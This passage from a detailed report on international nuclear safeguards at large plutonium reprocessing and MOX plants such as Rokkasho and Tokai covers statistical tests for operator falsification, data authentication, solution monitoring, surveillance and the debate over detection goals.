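An operator could also put the whole 8 kg on two batches, overstating each by 4 kg. Any decent measurement of either batch would reveal this, but a random sample of five would miss both batches 63 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, the inspectors would have to measure 19 of the 25. D would also become erratic, near zero if the sample missed both batches, about 20 kg if it included one, and about 40 kg if it included both. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a Los Alamos paper, attributes the larger spread of D under falsification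 to this sampling effect.

The test of single items is therefore better at finding a few large falsifications, and D is better at finding many small ones. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2023) reports that the IAEA's sampling plans have assumed only the test of single items, and analyses what happens when inspectors add D. Where inspectors already apply both tests, their chance of detecting a falsification should be somewhat higher than the plan assumes.

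Both tests need error estimates, which the inspectors can get from earlier inspections without relying on the operator. Random error scatters the differences between the operator's and inspectors' values within one inspection. Systematic errors that last for only one period shift the average difference from one inspection to the next. Burr and colleagues simulated how many earlier measurements are needed to estimate these errors. Four pairs of values from two inspections were probably too few to estimate σ_D usefully, and the sample size that inspectors would plan from them was typically off by about 13 items in a group of 200. With more data, that error fell to between six and eight items. Inspectors can usually collect ten pairs from each of three to five inspections, but a new plant has no earlier inspections.

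### Combining D with MUF

Inspectors can also correct MUF by subtracting D from it. To do this, they give each difference the same sign in D as the item has in MUF. Outputs count as negative in the balance, so the overstated batches make D −8.25 kg, and MUF − D is 1.5 + 8.25 = 9.75 kg. This is in effect the balance that the inspectors would have calculated from their own measurements.

The operator's measurement errors appear in both MUF and D, so they cancel in the subtraction. The variance of MUF − D is therefore σ_D² − σ_MUF², which can be smaller than the variance of either statistic alone. Avenhaus and colleagues illustrate this with a loss of 5 kg, a σ_MUF of 2.9 kg and a σ_D of 4.0 kg. The following table compares the chances of detection for their figures:

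| What the operator does about the missing 5 kg | MUF | D | MUF − D | MUF − 0.52 × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honest figures | 53% | 5% | 56% | 80% |
| Covers half of it with false figures | 22% | 15% | 56% | 60% |
| Covers all of it with false figures | 5% | 35% | 56% | 37% |

(Arithmetic on the example's variances, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent for each test. The weight of 0.52 in the last column is σ_MUF² ÷ σ_D².)

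An operator can defeat the MUF test by falsifying enough data to cover the whole loss, or the D test by falsifying none, but the choice makes no difference to the MUF − D test. Avenhaus and colleagues proved that MUF − D is the best test for a single balance period when the operator covers the whole loss by overstating every item in a group by the same amount.

MUF − D also does not depend on the operator's systematic error, so a missing or exaggerated figure for that error does no harm. But it does depend on how accurate the inspectors' own measurements are. In a second example, where σ_D is 7.3 kg, the chance of detection falls to 19 percent, although MUF alone would still detect an undisguised loss 53 percent of the time. When the variance of D is more than twice the variance of MUF, as it is here, the inspectors' data add more error than they remove, and two separate tests can do better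 than the combined one.

Another argument for separate tests is practical. The operator often tests MUF for its own purposes. If the inspectors use a different statistic for the same month, the two may reach opposite conclusions about the same plutonium, and somebody then has to decide which conclusion to act on.

*Verification of the near real time accountancy data* concludes that MUF − D is no longer the best test for a series of balances, and that a combination weighted by the variances, which Jaech had proposed earlier, detects a diversion more often. As the last column of the table shows, giving D less weight raises the chance of detecting an undisguised loss from 56 to 80 percent, but lowers it to 37 percent if the operator covers the whole loss with false figures. The lower weight is therefore a good choice only if something makes falsification difficult.

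A series of balances makes falsification somewhat easier to detect, because false figures have to be consistent from one balance to the next. An operator who overstates the closing inventory for March has to start April with the same overstated figure, and must then either falsify April's figures too or let the loss appear in April's MUF. In the analysis, these constraints count as additional chances of detection.

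Other statisticians have tried to avoid fixed weights. *Use of (D, MUF) and maximum-likelihood methods for detecting falsification and diversion* compares two separate tests with a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much better some mixture of theft and falsification explains the data than honest measurement does. The likelihood-ratio test detected more when the operator combined theft with falsification.

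Inspectors can often apply the tests for series of MUFs to MUF − D as well. *International safeguards for a MOX facility* did this to study falsification spread over many periods at a modern fuel factory. According to Richet and colleagues, the IAEA's NMAX program for the Japanese MOX plants produced three running statistics: MUF, D and "IMUF", presumably the inspectors' version of MUF. So the agency has kept the separate tests alongside a combined one.

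### From diskettes to a single computer

Inspectors have months to compare figures when the balance is yearly, but when it is drawn up every ten days they need both the operator's data and their own within days. *IAEA verification of materials accounting in commercial reprocessing plants*, a Los Alamos paper written while the large plants were still being designed, said this might require inspectors to be present continuously and to make more measurements on site.

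Early inspectors moved their data by hand. At Karlsruhe, they began carrying it back to headquarters on floppy discs instead of in bags of paper. Tokai's operator gave inspectors its accounting data and some operating data on floppy discs, and the inspectors had software to store the data, do the calculations and report the results. This was much quicker than copying figures from logbooks, but the operator's staff still collected the readings and put them on the discs. Ehinger and Johnson concluded from Tokai that inspectors need a secure line from the instruments to their own computer, and that installing such lines in a finished plant is nearly impossible.

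At Rokkasho, the inspectors receive many readings directly. On 80 tanks and other vessels, equipment splits the signal from the operator's sensor, sending one branch to the plant's control room and the other to the inspectors' cabinet in the same building, and from there to their central computer. On the 12 most important vessels, the inspectors have their own pressure gauges, connected to the same dip tubes as the operator's. The neutron detectors on the gloveboxes send their counts through 30 hubs and a fibre-optic loop to a computer that records the time of each count.

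The inspectors' computer also receives the operator's declarations and the laboratory's results. Ehinger and Johnson list what such a system should do:

- compare the data automatically as they arrive, and draw attention to discrepancies and changes of schedule,
- show whether each instrument is working properly,
- let an inspector go from a summary down to the individual readings, and
- encrypt or otherwise protect everything in transmission.

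They also want no physical connection between this computer and the plant's operating systems, so that a fault or an intruder on the inspectors' side cannot interfere with a plant that contains plutonium solution. The system should hold the operator's schedules as well as the operator's accounts, because a tank that empties at an unexpected time is easier to notice if the computer can compare that time with the schedule.

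Rokkasho is in a remote part of northern Japan, far from the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna. Ehinger and Johnson suggest that a plant closer to Vienna could rely more on inspectors and less on expensive automatic equipment.

J-MOX, still under construction next door, will be more automated. Chew and colleagues describe plans for more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras, which will transmit their data to a central server. The IAEA, the Japanese state and JNFL each develop some of the equipment, using standard components and software so that the systems work together. A joint technical committee must approve the requirements, designs and test results before each shared system moves to its next stage.

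### The operator declares first

A fast connection also creates a risk that data will reach the operator too early. If the operator of the invented plant had known which five batches the inspectors would measure, it could have reported those five correctly and overstated the other 20 by 0.40 kg each. D would have been close to zero, and MUF would still have been 1.5 kg.

Ehinger and Johnson therefore recommend that neither the operator nor the state should normally receive the IAEA's verification data until the IAEA has the operator's declaration. The rule includes the state because it might pass the results on. On shared instruments, software can enforce the rule by delaying the operator's and state's access to the data. Everyone has to wait for the operator's declaration, so the operator's accounting system has to be quick.

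A stricter version is the mailbox declaration, which the IAEA's 2019 design guidance lists among the additional measures for large plants. The operator usually files its figures in a secure store as the work proceeds and can't change them afterwards, so it commits to every figure before it knows which ones will be checked. Inspectors then arrive at short notice and compare the figures with what they find.

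Rokkasho's inflexible sampling system makes this difficult, because the inspectors have to give the operator their schedule in advance. The operator therefore knows which tanks the inspectors have chosen, though not their results. It could still falsify its declarations for the other tanks if it has not yet submitted them. The inspectors' live readings of level and density limit what it could plausibly report, but they don't reveal the plutonium concentration.

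### Proving where a reading came from

When the operator and inspectors use the same instrument, D shows only whether the operator reported what the instrument displayed. If both parties read 3,000 litres from one gauge, D is zero even if the gauge is wrong. The comparison therefore cannot detect that somebody has adjusted the gauge to read high.

Splitting the signal has a similar limit. It gives the inspectors a copy that the operator's computers have not handled, but whatever happened to the signal before the split affects both copies. The inspectors therefore have to authenticate the data, which means establishing that they come from the stated instrument and that nobody has altered them. *Authentication of Nuclear Material Assays Made with In-Plant Instruments*, another Los Alamos paper, was already developing a general approach to this when the IAEA was only considering whether to use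 operators' instruments. The methods at Rokkasho, as Ehinger and Johnson list them, protect different stretches of the path:

| Part of the path | How somebody could falsify the data | What inspectors can do |
|---|---|---|
| Dip tube and air supply | Change the air flow or block the tube | Monitor the air flow, attach a portable pressure gauge |
| Gauge or detector | Adjust it or replace it | Seal its enclosure, test it with a sealed standard or radioactive source |
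| Cable | Cut in and feed a false signal | Use protected conduit, test the cable with portable equipment |
| Computer and network | Alter or replace stored data | Encrypt and digitally sign the data, restrict access with passwords |

(The second column is an interpretation of what each method protects against.)

At Rokkasho, only the input and output accountability tanks have special transmitters for checking the air flow, because those tanks matter most to the material balance. Inspectors can check optical cables with a reflectometer, which sends a pulse of light down the fibre and locates any break or joint from the reflection.

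Inspectors can also compare readings that ought to agree. If one tank loses 500 litres, the tank it feeds should gain about 500, so an operator who falsified one gauge would have to falsify its neighbour as well. Such comparisons make consistent falsification laborious, and inspectors can learn much more from the tank records by following them continuously. Ehinger and Johnson also want outside specialists to try to defeat every system, shared or not, and they call for the same level of assurance that banks and intelligence services expect for their own sensitive data.

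### Following a sample to the laboratory

Inspectors still need samples to measure the plutonium concentration, and the operator's equipment takes them. The inspectors have to make sure that a sample comes from the right tank and that nobody exchanges or dilutes it on the way.

At Rokkasho, the inspectors load empty sampling jugs into a feeding machine. The operator sends each jug to a sampling bench and then on to the inspectors' laboratory. Light beams that the inspectors own and control detect each jug as it passes. The system records the travel time for each part of the journey and checks that a jug meant for the inspectors has not gone to the operator's laboratory instead. A jug moving at 20 metres a second travels through 200 metres of pipe in ten seconds, so even a one-minute stop would be obvious. The system also has to confirm that each sampling point is still connected to the tank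 the operator declared.

Rokkasho's laboratory is on site, as LASCAR, the international forum on large reprocessing plants, had recommended. The IAEA and the Japanese state share it. Without it, inspectors would have to dry small samples and ship them to the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna. The on-site laboratory can handle larger samples, gives equally good results sooner, and returns its waste to the process. The operator has less paperwork and fewer samples to prepare, and the inspectors have less reason to worry about tampering.

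Euratom, the European safeguards agency, opened a similar laboratory at Sellafield in Britain, where results were available within 48 hours, according to Nuclear Engineering International. At full capacity, 64 kg of plutonium would pass through Rokkasho in two working days, so results that took that long would arrive too late to stop a transfer but well before the next ten-day inventory.

Sharing a laboratory raises the same questions as sharing a gauge. The IAEA's design guidance describes an on-site laboratory that the IAEA staffs and controls itself. At Rokkasho, the IAEA shares the laboratory with the state, so they need procedures that let each reach its own result. These cover who has custody of the samples, who controls the instruments and software, and when the IAEA shares its data with the state. They also have to agree on who pays, because building and running such a laboratory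 can be expensive.

### Documents that stay on the site

Inspectors need some information that is commercially valuable or would help another country build a reprocessing plant. Operators often treat process information as proprietary, but inspectors who don't know how the pipes run can't tell whether a tank has an undeclared outlet.

The usual solution is to keep such documents at the plant, under seal in a controlled area or cabinet. At Rokkasho, both the IAEA and the state have seals on them. Inspectors can consult the drawings there but not take them away, and they can tell from the seals whether anyone has opened the store between visits. Where even this is too sensitive, inspectors can often check a design indirectly, by watching tests or examining the surrounding equipment. The IAEA requires that protecting secrets not create "blind spots" in the plant. Live data need similar rules,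 and Ehinger and Johnson recommend settling them early in the design of the inspectors' computer system.

### Shared or separate instruments

Joint use can mean two quite different arrangements. In their appendix, Ehinger and Johnson describe 18 kinds of safeguards equipment at Rokkasho:

| Who uses the equipment | Number of kinds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The IAEA and the state | 12 | Gauges on the 12 most important vessels, scales for the product canisters |
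| The IAEA, the state and the operator | 5 | Sensors on 80 other vessels, neutron detectors on the gloveboxes |
| The IAEA alone | 1 | Portable instruments for checking bottles of uranium powder |

(Counted from their descriptions, leaving out software. The first row includes the sampling system, which the operator owns and also uses for its own samples.)

Most of the sharing is therefore between the two inspectorates. This saves the money and space that a second set of instruments would need. It is fairly safe if the worry is theft by an employee or a dishonest operator, but less reassuring if the suspect is the state itself.

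LASCAR's advice is less clear than later summaries suggest. In one place, Ehinger and Johnson report that the forum preferred independent instruments but accepted the operator's instruments where space or money was short. In another, they report that it recommended joint-use systems, "preferably operator systems". The forum's main conclusion, according to Kurihara's *The Conclusions of the LASCAR Forum*, was that a wide range of effective techniques was available for the large plants of the 1990s.

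The inspectors planned to share the operator's instrument for measuring plutonium in drums of lightly contaminated waste from the powder line, but gave up the plan because they could not justify the cost of authenticating the instrument. Instead, an inspector now measures randomly chosen drums with a portable gamma-ray detector, which takes about 15 minutes per drum and should detect less than a gram of plutonium. Looking back over the whole project, Ehinger and Johnson think it might have been cheaper for the IAEA to own and control the measuring equipment from the start. They know the plant well, but they give no total for either option, so readers cannot check this judgement.

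Separate instruments aren't always fully independent either. The inspectors' gauges on the most important tanks use the same dip tubes as the operator's, so the metal sheaths that trapped air in the input tank would have caused errors in both. The detectors that measure plutonium in crates of waste count neutrons from curium, another element in spent fuel, and convert the count to plutonium using a ratio that the operator supplies, so an error in the ratio makes the result wrong. A better check uses a different physical method, because the two instruments are then unlikely to have the same fault. At Rokkasho, the operator measures the empty hulls with an active method, while the inspectors' counters record the neutrons that the hulls emit by themselves.

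No plant has room to duplicate every instrument, so independent measurement has to be reserved for some points. The case for it is strongest at those that dominate the material balance: the input and output tanks, the product canisters and the samples. An error or falsification there affects every kilogram that passes through. For the many smaller tanks in between, a split signal with good seals is probably enough, because a false reading would also have to agree with the readings from the tanks on either side. Rokkasho's equipment roughly follows this division.

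J-MOX will still rely heavily on sharing. JNFL will own the system that measures plutonium left in the gloveboxes there, and Los Alamos is developing it under contract. As of 2024, according to Chew and colleagues, the IAEA still had to work out how to split the system's signals securely and authenticate the data, and it had asked for American support to work on this with Los Alamos. This time the work is starting before installation. Working with the system's developer should make the technical work easier, but it is also a good reason to have somebody else test the result.

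## Monitoring the process between inventories

At full capacity, about 320 kg of plutonium would pass through Rokkasho in the ten days between inventories. Inspectors who relied on the balance alone would learn nothing about those ten days until the balance closed, and even then measurement error could hide a loss of 8 kg.

Rokkasho's planners never expected the balance alone to reveal a loss of that size. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the IAEA therefore added measures to give assurance of "Operations as Declared", meaning that the plant is operating as the operator says. The main measure for the liquid part of the plant is solution monitoring, the continuous recording of level, density and temperature in the process tanks. Cameras, seals, radiation detectors and short-notice visits support it.

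In *A consideration about Solution Monitoring application*, Kikuchi and Masuda of Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center expected near-real-time accountancy to detect 8 kg lost abruptly within a month at Rokkasho, but doubted that it would detect the same amount lost gradually. They hoped that monitoring the process more closely would reveal small losses too.

### From strip charts to software

Inspectors first tried solution monitoring at Karlsruhe, where pens recorded the state of each tank on moving strips of paper. They copied events from the charts of 25 selected tanks, and several times used these records to resolve a discrepancy or confirm what the operator had declared. An experienced inspector could see at a glance what the plant was doing. Ehinger and Johnson consider this an advantage over later plants, where inspectors have to search a database. At Tokai, electronic gauges replaced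 the charts, but inspectors still relied largely on simple graphs and their own experience to interpret the data.

Software now does most of the searching. A package from the European Commission's research centre had been in use for several years at La Hague, the French commercial plant, when Richir, Dechamp and colleagues (2007) described it. The centre was also introducing it at Thorp, the large British plant at Sellafield, and using it for training and support at Rokkasho.

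At Rokkasho, monitoring works roughly as follows:

1. **Record.** The inspectors' computer collects readings from 92 vessels, 12 with the inspectors' own precise gauges and 80 with signals split from the operator's instruments.
2. **Find events.** The software divides each tank's history into waits, when the level should change only through measurement error, and events such as a filling or a transfer.
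3. **Compare with a reference.** Each type of event has a reference pattern. If a tank that normally empties steadily in an hour stops halfway, the software raises an alarm.
4. **Match sender and receiver.** The software calculates the volume that left one tank and compares it with the volume that arrived in the next.
5. **Investigate.** An inspector looks into the alarms and asks the operator about any that the schedule does not explain.

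*Self-Authentication of Solution Monitoring Data for Large Reprocessing Facilities* (Suzuki and Burr, 2009) points out that this amounts to treating every key tank as a small material balance area and closing its balance very often. Each balance covers little material, so its error is small in kilograms. But there are many balances, and systematic errors persist from one to the next, as they do in the whole plant's accounts.

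### One transfer

Suppose the tank from the earlier example, with 3,000 litres of solution at 5 g of plutonium per litre, empties into the next tank. The gauges give these volumes:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending tank | 3,000 litres | 200 litres | −2,800 litres |
| Receiving tank | 150 litres | 2,938 litres | +2,788 litres |

Twelve litres, containing 60 g of plutonium, appear to be missing. If each volume measurement has an error of 0.05 percent, as on Rokkasho's best vessels, the standard deviation of the difference is 2.1 litres. A gap of 12 litres would be suspicious if gauge error were the only source of uncertainty.

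But some solution stays in the pipe after a transfer, and two calibration tables never agree perfectly. Inspectors therefore need to know what gap is normal for this pair of tanks. Suppose the last 20 transfers came out 8 litres short on average, with a standard deviation of 5 litres. The latest gap is only 4 litres above average, which is unremarkable. If 100 litres (0.5 kg of plutonium) had disappeared on the way, the gap would have been about 108 litres, or 20 standard deviations above average.

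A slow loss is harder to detect. The plant would need about 457 such transfers to move 6.4 tonnes of plutonium in a year, so a loss of 8 kg spread evenly over them is only 3.5 litres per transfer. No single transfer would look odd, so the inspectors would have to add up the differences. After correction for the usual 8 litres, the year's total would have a standard deviation of about 520 litres, or 2.6 kg of plutonium, nearly all of it because the correction is estimated from only 20 transfers. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a loss of 8 kg would raise an alarm about 92 percent of the time.

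This is far better than the 8 percent for the illustrative plant's yearly balance, but it depends on two favourable assumptions. The first 20 transfers must be free of loss, because the correction would otherwise include that loss, and the calibrations must stay the same. If either tank's reading drifted by 0.1 percent, the apparent loss over a year would be 6.4 kg, close to what the inspectors are trying to detect.

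### Estimates of the benefit

The published estimates depend on much the same assumptions. *Solution monitoring* (1997), a Los Alamos paper, used simulated data from Rokkasho, first for three tanks and then for 15. The team checked each tank for lost volume and mass, both during and between transfers. Monitoring improved the detection of abrupt losses. Whether it helped with slow ones depended on a bias correction like the 8 litres above, which the team also suggested estimating from about 20 transfers known to be free of loss. The correction works less well when the amount left in the pipes varies a lot between transfers.

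*Enhanced safeguards via solution monitoring*, another Los Alamos study, estimates that under certain assumptions monitoring would reduce the standard deviation of the yearly balance from about 17 kg to about 4 kg. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, that would raise the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss from 12 to 64 percent. Even in this favourable case, the chance is below the 90 to 95 percent that the IAEA's advisers recommended, and such a reduction is not always possible, according to the study.

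Suzuki and Burr simulated four tanks in a row, with inspectors getting trustworthy readings from their own gauges on only the first and last. Sudden losses at the second tank stood out. They then simulated a small, steady loss there over 30 batches. Without systematic errors, the accumulated differences grew on either side of the second tank and stayed flat further on, which showed where the loss was. When each tank had its own systematic error, the differences drifted up or down unpredictably. They concluded that monitoring has a high chance of detecting an abrupt change, but that a small, protracted one is difficult to detect.

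Combining such results with those of the balance raises a further problem. Burr, DeMuth and colleagues (2012), in *Status Report for Development of Advanced Process Monitoring Concepts for IAEA Safeguards*, give the formula for two independent checks:

**Chance of detection = 1 − (chance that the balance misses the loss × chance that monitoring misses it)**

If the balance has an 8 percent chance of detecting a particular loss and monitoring has a 50 percent chance, their combined chance is 1 − 0.92 × 0.50 = 54 percent. False alarm rates combine the same way, so two checks at 5 percent each have a combined rate of almost 10 percent.

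However, the two checks are often not independent, because the accounts and the monitoring software both use the tank gauges and calibration tables. A single error could therefore cause both checks to miss a loss. Burr and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is unsuitable where the checks share instruments, and were developing other methods for those cases.

The right threshold also depends on the number of checks. If the software checked 92 vessels twice a day for 200 days, it would make 36,800 checks a year. With a threshold of three standard deviations, about 50 would raise a false alarm. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the year to 5 percent, the threshold would have to be about 4.7 standard deviations. In the example above, that is 24 litres, or 0.12 kg of plutonium, so the software would still catch a sudden loss of any importance. A stricter threshold does more to hinder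 the detection of slow losses, which are already difficult to distinguish from drift.

In 2012, Burr and colleagues were still evaluating the false-alarm rate of a combined system. They had hoped to test their methods on old data from Barnwell, where engineers had removed known amounts of uranium, but problems made the data less useful than expected. They wrote that a quantitative measure of what monitoring adds to safeguards "has not been well developed". There is no agreed overall detection probability for the combined measures at Rokkasho. Each published figure applies to a particular pattern of loss, and averaging the figures would require estimating how likely each pattern is.

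### Innocent changes and blind spots

Several harmless events look like a loss. Suppose 5 litres of water evaporate overnight from a tank holding 3,000 litres. The level falls just as it would if someone had taken 5 litres of solution, although all the plutonium is still there. In principle, inspectors could detect the evaporation by measuring density, because the remaining solution is slightly denser. But with the density of 1,100 kg per cubic metre used earlier, the increase is only about 0.015 percent, and the IAEA's target for random error in density is 0.05 percent. Inspectors can therefore recognize heavy evaporation from the density, but not the evaporation of a few litres.

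Faults in the air supply can also change a reading when no solution has moved, as when a dip tube is partly blocked. Comparison with neighbouring tanks helps, and Ehinger and Johnson write that detailed analysis of the data can often confirm that the tubes and air flows are sound. Someone still has to explain each odd reading.

Reference patterns also depend on the plant doing the same things in the same way. When the operator rinses equipment, recycles solution or interrupts a transfer, there may be no suitable pattern for comparison. Ehinger and Johnson therefore want operators to follow standard procedures that software can recognize, and designers to keep recycling to a minimum. This helps inspectors most in a plant that runs steadily, which Rokkasho is unlikely to do in its first years.

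Kikuchi and Masuda go further and consider solution monitoring impossible for extraction and evaporation, where the composition and density of the liquid keep changing. Rokkasho does have neutron detectors on its extraction equipment and a special pressure gauge in the plutonium evaporator. These can show inspectors that conditions have changed, but they do not provide a simple match between input and output.

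Level and density measurements also leave the plutonium concentration uncertain, so researchers are looking for instruments that follow the plutonium itself. Japan's Atomic Energy Agency and JNFL have developed a neutron system for purified solution. Sekine, Lafleur and colleagues tried to extend this kind of monitoring to solutions full of radioactive waste products, using a waste tank at Tokai (*Feasibility Study Result of Advanced Solution Measurement and Monitoring Technology*). They found that combining gamma-ray and neutron measurements could possibly track changes in the amount of plutonium. In the United States, Coble and Meier analysed gamma-ray spectra from the H-Canyon plant to look for abnormal operation (*Monitoring Aqueous Reprocessing Systems for Detection of Facility Misuse*, 2019). They used real spectra but only notional diversions, so the work does not show how often the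 method would detect an actual loss.

### Seals, cameras and visits

Once the plutonium is in sealed canisters, inspectors can follow it with containment and surveillance, which show whether anyone has moved it. At Rokkasho, they first measure each canister of MOX powder. Neutron counters and eight cameras then cover the two routes to the stores. Inside the stores, cameras over the storage pits form one layer of protection. The second layer is made up of neutron detectors at the entrance hatch, the unloading point and the personnel door, a metal seal on the back door, and another camera.

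With two layers, inspectors need not measure every canister again if a camera fails, because the seal and detectors can still show that nothing has left. Cameras and radiation detectors also track the spent fuel from the moment it arrives. Spent fuel gives off both neutrons and gamma rays, whereas used reactor parts give off only gamma rays, so the detectors can tell the two kinds of shipment apart.

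None of this equipment corrects a wrong measurement. If a canister held less plutonium than recorded when it entered the store, the record would stay wrong even under perfect surveillance.

Inspectors also spend many hours reviewing surveillance pictures from the roughly 70 cameras, even with improved software. Ehinger and Johnson would like to replace some cameras with more inventive automatic systems, but they put more value on having well-trained inspectors in the plant. On short-notice visits, inspectors can watch an operation, take a random sample or ask for the operating records. They can also check whether the waste contains the expected amounts of elements such as curium and americium, since an unusual mixture might mean that the plant is not running as declared.

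### The dispute over the 8 kg goal

Experts have long disputed whether all this makes up for insensitive balances, and both sides can cite the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agreement calls for timely detection and also for deterrence "by the risk of early detection". The agreement left the key terms undefined, and the agency's advisory group later quantified them.

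Marvin Miller estimated in 1990 that a yearly balance at Rokkasho could not reliably detect losses smaller than about 246 kg. He argued that safeguards should be judged by the size of the loss they can reliably detect. According to Lyman, Miller was concerned about the credibility of the international system, and he also thought strict international goals would make national accounting strict enough to deter thieves inside a plant.

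Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, took up the argument in 2005, noting that the IAEA once had a separate, looser goal based on what measurements could detect. The agency left this goal out of its revised criteria in 1991, which some people saw as a tightening of standards. Lyman suspects that the omission may instead have hidden an embarrassing weakness. Dropping the looser goal did not make the instruments more accurate, so the stricter goal remained just as hard to meet.

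The critics' best evidence comes from working plants. Discrepancies at several plutonium plants remained unresolved for years. At Thorp, a large leak went unnoticed for months, although the operator had described its near-real-time accountancy as fully operational. NPPP (2016), a University of Texas project that opposes the spread of reprocessing, cites failures in Japan, France, Britain and Iran. It blames the lack of improvement on industry opposition to intrusive inspections, concerns about national sovereignty, and cost, and calls for a freeze on new recycling plants.

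Lyman had less evidence about Rokkasho itself. He had seen no report claiming that the IAEA could meet its goals there, and he concluded, partly from private communications, that the agency was also unconvinced that it could. The lack of a report is weak evidence, but four years later Ehinger and Johnson openly conceded the point about measurement. Johnson had spent 25 years at the IAEA, according to *Safeguards for Reprocessing*, Cohen's interview with her, so this was an insider's criticism.

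Lyman also argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms in return for a better chance of detection. This would help detect sudden losses. In the illustrative month, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent would raise the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg from 60 to 86 percent. But if the 8 kg were lost over a year with unchanged calibrations, the chance would rise from 8 to 27 percent, only 7 points above the false-alarm rate.

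Supporters of the Rokkasho approach accept that the balance is too weak on its own. Burr, Coulter and colleagues (2003), in *Solution Monitoring*, expected measurement error at large plants to be too great to meet the statistical goals, but wrote that many people believed the right combination of accounting, monitoring and surveillance could safeguard such plants effectively. Burr, Coulter and Wangen, in *Simulation and Analysis of Plutonium Reprocessing Plant Data*, add that tank records help inspectors find and resolve anomalies, and the experience at Karlsruhe supports this. Simulations of sudden losses also consistently favour monitoring.

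They lack both a demonstration against slow losses and a record of routine operation at Rokkasho. The critics therefore have the better case on the goal as the IAEA's advisers expressed it, a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg. But a yearly figure such as Miller's is a poor guide to the chance of a state quickly removing a bomb's worth of plutonium unnoticed, because monitoring is best at detecting quick removals.

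Members of the team that developed Rokkasho's safeguards said the most important factor in their success was "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, the state and the operator. Lyman raises the more awkward objection that safeguards matter most where a state does not cooperate. He also complains that the IAEA has to share its on-site laboratory with the operator, although Ehinger and Johnson say it is shared with the state.

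Deterrence might still work where detection is uncertain, since a state cannot be sure which anomaly will prompt a visit. Suzuki and Burr tried to model this as a game between an inspector and an operator. In their model, falsification was more attractive at a tank without trustworthy readings, and raising the operator's assumed anxiety about being caught did not make it less attractive. They assumed the penalties and rewards themselves, and concluded that the deterrent effect at tanks without trustworthy readings needed further study.

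## Explaining a balance that does not close

An alarm can mean that somebody has taken plutonium, that a clerk left out a batch, that a gauge drifted, or that powder settled where instruments can't measure it well. The operator and the inspectors have to find out which. If that takes longer than a month, they miss the timeliness goal for separated plutonium, no matter how early the alarm came.

### From the records to the clean-out

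It makes sense to begin with the checks that cost little and leave those that stop the plant until last:

1. Recheck the data. Somebody who did not prepare the balance recalculates it and looks for missing batches, swapped samples, copying errors and readings from the wrong moment.
2. Recheck the calibration. Technicians test gauges, scales and laboratory instruments against standards, and compare each tank with its neighbours.
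3. Look for hold-up and waste. Staff measure the radiation from pipes and gloveboxes, and sample filters, waste tanks and the sumps that collect leaks.
4. Remeasure the inventory, with new samples and preferably a second laboratory.
5. Clean out the equipment and measure what comes out.
6. Report whatever remains unexplained. The inspectors then have to decide whether they can still conclude that nobody has diverted material.

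NRTA helps with the early steps because another balance soon follows. Suppose the illustrative plant, whose monthly alarm threshold was 6.9 kg, has a MUF of 9 kg in March. Different causes would lead to different results in April and May:

| Cause | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| March's closing inventory was measured 9 kg too low | 9 kg | −9 kg | 0 |
| 9 kg went into the waste unrecorded in March | 9 kg | 0 | 0 |
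| A thief took 9 kg in March | 9 kg | 0 | 0 |
| The input tank began to read 9 kg a month too high | 9 kg | 9 kg | 9 kg |
| 9 kg a month began to settle in the equipment | 9 kg | 9 kg | 9 kg |
| A thief began to take 9 kg a month | 9 kg | 9 kg | 9 kg |

(Illustrative, ignoring all other measurement error.)

If April's MUF is about −9 kg, the likely cause is an error in March's closing inventory, and nobody needs to open any equipment. The other patterns only narrow the search. A single theft produces the same pattern as an unrecorded transfer, and a continuing theft produces the same pattern as a bad calibration or a growing deposit, so somebody still has to find the material.

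Remeasuring does not help if the material is hard to measure. Lyman describes a store of fuel scrap at Tokai that held 100 to 150 kg of plutonium, according to press reports of the mid-1990s. Moisture and other light elements in the scrap produced extra neutrons, which distorted the neutron counter's readings. The counter's precision on heavily contaminated scrap was 10 to 50 percent, against an international standard of 4 percent. With an error of 10 percent on 150 kg, a loss would have to reach about 49 kg before inspectors could detect it reliably. The IAEA wanted the operator to purify the scrap chemically so that a laboratory could analyse a uniform material, but the two sides did not agree on a programme until 1998.

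The last step can also take years. In 2002, Euratom reported an "unacceptable amount" of plutonium unaccounted for at the French plant at Cadarache. It reported high values again for 2003, and accepted the operator's explanation only in 2004. The operator attributed the discrepancy to old, poorly described material and to differences between the inspectors' measurements and its own. Lyman blames such delays partly on the IAEA's reluctance to treat an unresolved discrepancy as a breach of a safeguards agreement. Without the threat of being found in breach, an operator has little reason to stop production and clean out the plant.

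### Sixty-nine kilograms in the gloveboxes

In 1988, Japan's government-funded Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC) started up the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai, which made mixed-oxide fuel. Staff soon noticed that an unusual amount of powder was sticking to the equipment and collecting in cracks and corners. This hold-up added to MUF, which had reached about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994.

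WISE's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), a report from an anti-nuclear news service, describes how the powder was distributed. The production line had 17 gloveboxes, and PNC had expected each to retain about 1.5 kg of plutonium, or about 25 kg in total. Three of the boxes held a combined 43 kg. Officials admitted that they had known about the problem since 1988 and that the accumulation had risen sharply over the previous year.

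PNC and Los Alamos had developed a system to measure the powder without opening the gloveboxes. Its official margin of error was 10 percent, but some engineers thought it could be as high as 15 percent, the figure Lyman also gives. To see why the difference mattered, suppose the system found exactly 69 kg in the boxes. The apparent loss would then be zero, but inspectors would still have to allow for an error in the measurement:

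| Stated uncertainty | If it is one standard deviation | If it is a margin of two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | A loss of up to 11.4 kg is possible | A loss of up to 5.7 kg is possible |
| 15% | A loss of up to 17.0 kg is possible | A loss of up to 8.5 kg is possible |

(Arithmetic, at 95 percent confidence. Neither source explains which kind of uncertainty it means.)

At 15 percent uncertainty, the inspectors could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity on either reading. According to Lyman, the IAEA's position was that even if all 69 kg was hold-up, measurements from outside the boxes could not establish this with enough confidence.

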